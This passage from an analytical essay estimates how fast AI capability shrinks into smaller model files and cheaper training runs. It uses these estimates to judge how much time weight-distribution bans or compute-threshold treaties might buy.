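This rate is probably too fast. The largest reference model had fewer than a billion parameters, so the effective size of any large model is an extrapolation. The reference models' curve also assumes training on one trillion tokens, but Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, so part of the rise in density comes from training on more data per parameter. Five of the researchers work at the company ModelBest, and Tsinghua University credits the team with the MiniCPM models, one of which is among the densest in the study.

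The tests may overstate the ability of small models. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some training data contains material similar to the test questions and that some developers optimize too heavily for benchmarks. In Epoch's data, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in April 2024, against 31% for the GPT-4 of June 2023. Guessing gives 25%, so neither model showed much knowledge of science. On LMArena, however, Phi-3 Medium was 74 points behind GPT-4, which means users would prefer GPT-4's answer about 60% of the time.

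### Why facts don't shrink

Li tested whether the densing law also applies to facts. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but not the year a minor university was founded. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, from capital cities to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. If the law applied, the scores of models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

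The paper has serious flaws, but this result seems sound. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found that nearly a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code didn't score models the way the paper described. They tried several other ways of comparing models over time, and the gain stayed close to zero in each. They also call the densing law paper "very suspect", but don't give their reasons. They think Li's result doesn't refute the law in general, because models of a fixed size have improved a great deal at reasoning and programming.

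Li's estimates of closed models did not hold up as well. An early version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. After correcting the scoring and removing the bad questions, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion, and they don't trust that figure either.

Premise 5 is therefore much stronger for a ban meant to stop the spread of obscure knowledge than for one meant to stop the spread of skills such as finding flaws in software. Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses per token, so removing experts to save space would probably remove knowledge too.

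### Cheaper training is not the same as a smaller file

Many claims about algorithmic progress concern the cost of training and say nothing directly about size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one capability scale. They then modeled capability as

C = k ln F + b

The computation needed to train a model to a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of about six. This figure comes from k, which is how much capability rises with the natural logarithm of the number of training operations, and b, which is the quality of the methods. Since k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, the annual factor is e^(0.297/0.168).

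This figure is very uncertain. The central estimate is fourfold for one Llama family and 20-fold for another, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also assumed the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to check. Still, language models seem to have improved faster than earlier image-recognition systems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

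In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This is better evidence than outside estimates because Anthropic knows its own training runs. But Kaplan is describing capability and computation rather than file size, and a model that takes little computation to train can still fill a large file.

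To convert training efficiency into size, we can write the rule of six operations per parameter per token as

F ≈ 6ND

F is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Developers who want the most capability for their computation usually increase N and D in proportion, so F grows with the square of N. A sixfold saving in computation therefore divides the number of parameters by the square root of six, or about 2.4. For example, training 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A sixth of that is enough to train about 41 billion parameters on 820 billion tokens.

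The factor of 2.4 is only a rough guide, because developers can shrink a model further by training it on more text, as Meta did with Llama 3, or keep its size and use less data. In a mixture-of-experts model, N in this formula counts only the parameters used for each token. For K3 that is 104 billion, so we can infer little from the training compute about the other 2.7 trillion parameters in the file.

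### How long until K3's capability fits on a gaming card?

Suppose a model with K3's capability fit in 24 gigabytes, about the most that a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold while leaving room for a conversation. At K3's 4.5 bits per parameter, it would have 43 billion parameters. Uploading it would take under three hours at 20 Mbit/s and use less than half the data that an average US cable household uploads in a month.

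Going from 1,560 gigabytes to 24 is a 65-fold reduction, or six halvings. The time needed is

years = ln(reduction) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

The table gives the result for three rates. It also gives the results at those rates for DeepSeek V4-Flash, which would have to shrink to about a seventh of its size.

| How fast the necessary size falls | K3 to 24 GB | V4-Flash to 24 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 3.5 months | 21 months | 10 months |
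| Falls 2.4-fold a year | 4.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Halves every year | 6 years | 2.7 years |

Counting from K3's release, the densing law gives a date of April 2028, the rate converted from Ho and colleagues' estimate gives spring 2031, and a cautious assumed rate gives summer 2032. All three dates depend on the rate staying constant and applying to models as large as K3, on developers continuing to use about the same number of bits per parameter, and on "capability" meaning what the tests measure. Li's results suggest that no date would be right for obscure facts.

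In 2025, Epoch AI measured more directly how long frontier performance takes to reach a single gaming card. It calculated that a card could hold a model of up to about 28 billion parameters in one generation and 40 billion in the next, using four-bit weights. It compared the best open models within those limits with the best models of any size. The smaller models trailed by 6.3 months on a combined index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in LMArena ratings.

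If those lags still held, a model running on a gaming card could match K3's July 2026 scores by the summer of 2027, earlier than any date in the table. The date may be earlier partly because the closed models in Epoch AI's comparison were much smaller than K3. Another reason is that developers of small models are more likely to optimize for particular tests, and Epoch AI warns that the real lag may therefore be somewhat longer. The lag was longest on the measure that relies on users' preferences.

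A newer comparison shows that the gap has not closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model in September was three points behind the best closed one on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best model for a single graphics processor was 23 points behind. In yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the closed frontier first reached 51 points in early March 2026 and stood at 60 by mid-June. At that pace, 23 points is a little under nine months. One spring is too short a period to rely on, but the result falls inside Epoch's range.

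### Building an equivalent model

Cheaper training also offers a way around the file-size argument, because a developer who can afford to train a model as capable as the banned one doesn't need to copy it. An authority then has no transfer to intercept unless the developer decides to share the weights. As with a distilled student, it also has no known file to look for.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot used about an eleventh as many, 5.8 × 10^24, to train Kimi K2.5, which was released less than six months later and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5. But Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Moonshot may also have saved computation through distillation, since the teacher model's computation doesn't count toward the student's total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate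 for this reason.

Few groups can take this route today. K2.5 took nearly six times as much computation as the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would permit, and a model that took 10^26 operations used a hundred times the limit. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, matching the second model would take only 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit, after 2.6 years. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored would need about five years for such a run. After two more years of the same savings, they might need only about seven weeks, if the model fit in their memory. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, there is no yearly saving, and the computation needed would never fall to the limit.

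Within hours of Kaplan's disclosure, the forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computation. Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and may leave out the strongest. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods need about a third as much, so anyone trying to match it would still need about 10^26. If these guesses about private training runs are right, monitoring large clusters would still catch an attempt to match the strongest models of 2026, but it would not keep doing so for many years unless the authorities kept lowering the threshold.

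Retraining a model also requires data, skilled staff and months of work. Someone who receives a copy needs none of these. A government or a large company might retrain a banned model, and file size is no obstacle to that. A small group would probably wait for someone else to do it, so file size protects against small groups only until a capable small model is in circulation.

### How much time a ban might gain

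Large models remain better at difficult work, even where small ones score well on tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received in January 2025. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Open models therefore became useful for this kind of work later than test scores had suggested, and the ones that can do it have large files.

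However, size alone doesn't close the gap with closed models. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. If much of that lead comes from training, smaller models could eventually gain some of it.

A ban could also slow the research that makes models smaller. The MIRI draft would restrict AI research as well as training, and Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for such research. If the yearly factor fell from 2.4 to 1.2, matching K3 in 24 gigabytes would take 23 years instead of five. But a ban can't take back methods already published, and it would take effect while progress is speeding up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.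 If size reductions sped up by the same amount, the five years would become about two and a half. If the ban covered only some countries, research elsewhere could continue at that pace.

A rule aimed only at the newest closed models might gain some time even without slowing research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI estimated in October 2025. Mozilla estimates the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In yaroslavvb's data, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

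These measurements have biases in both directions. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. If testers run more closed models than open ones, that luck makes the gap look longer than it is. But Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* says the true gap is probably larger, because companies don't always release their best models. Anthropic's own chart supports this. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post, the chart includes unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is far ahead of Fable 5.2.

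A government would gain roughly four months by keeping one closed model from spreading while open developers carried on as before. The first open equivalent would probably also be a very large file, and a version small enough to run on a gaming card might follow some months later. A ban that also stopped open developers could gain more time, especially if those developers depend on distilling closed models.

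How useful those months are depends on whether the ban targets the newest models or a fixed dangerous ability. A ban on the newest models will usually cover large files, and defenders can use four months to repair software flaws that a new model has revealed. But the ability to help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after newer models have overtaken the first one that had it. To contain that ability, a government would have to cover more models every year as the necessary file became smaller.
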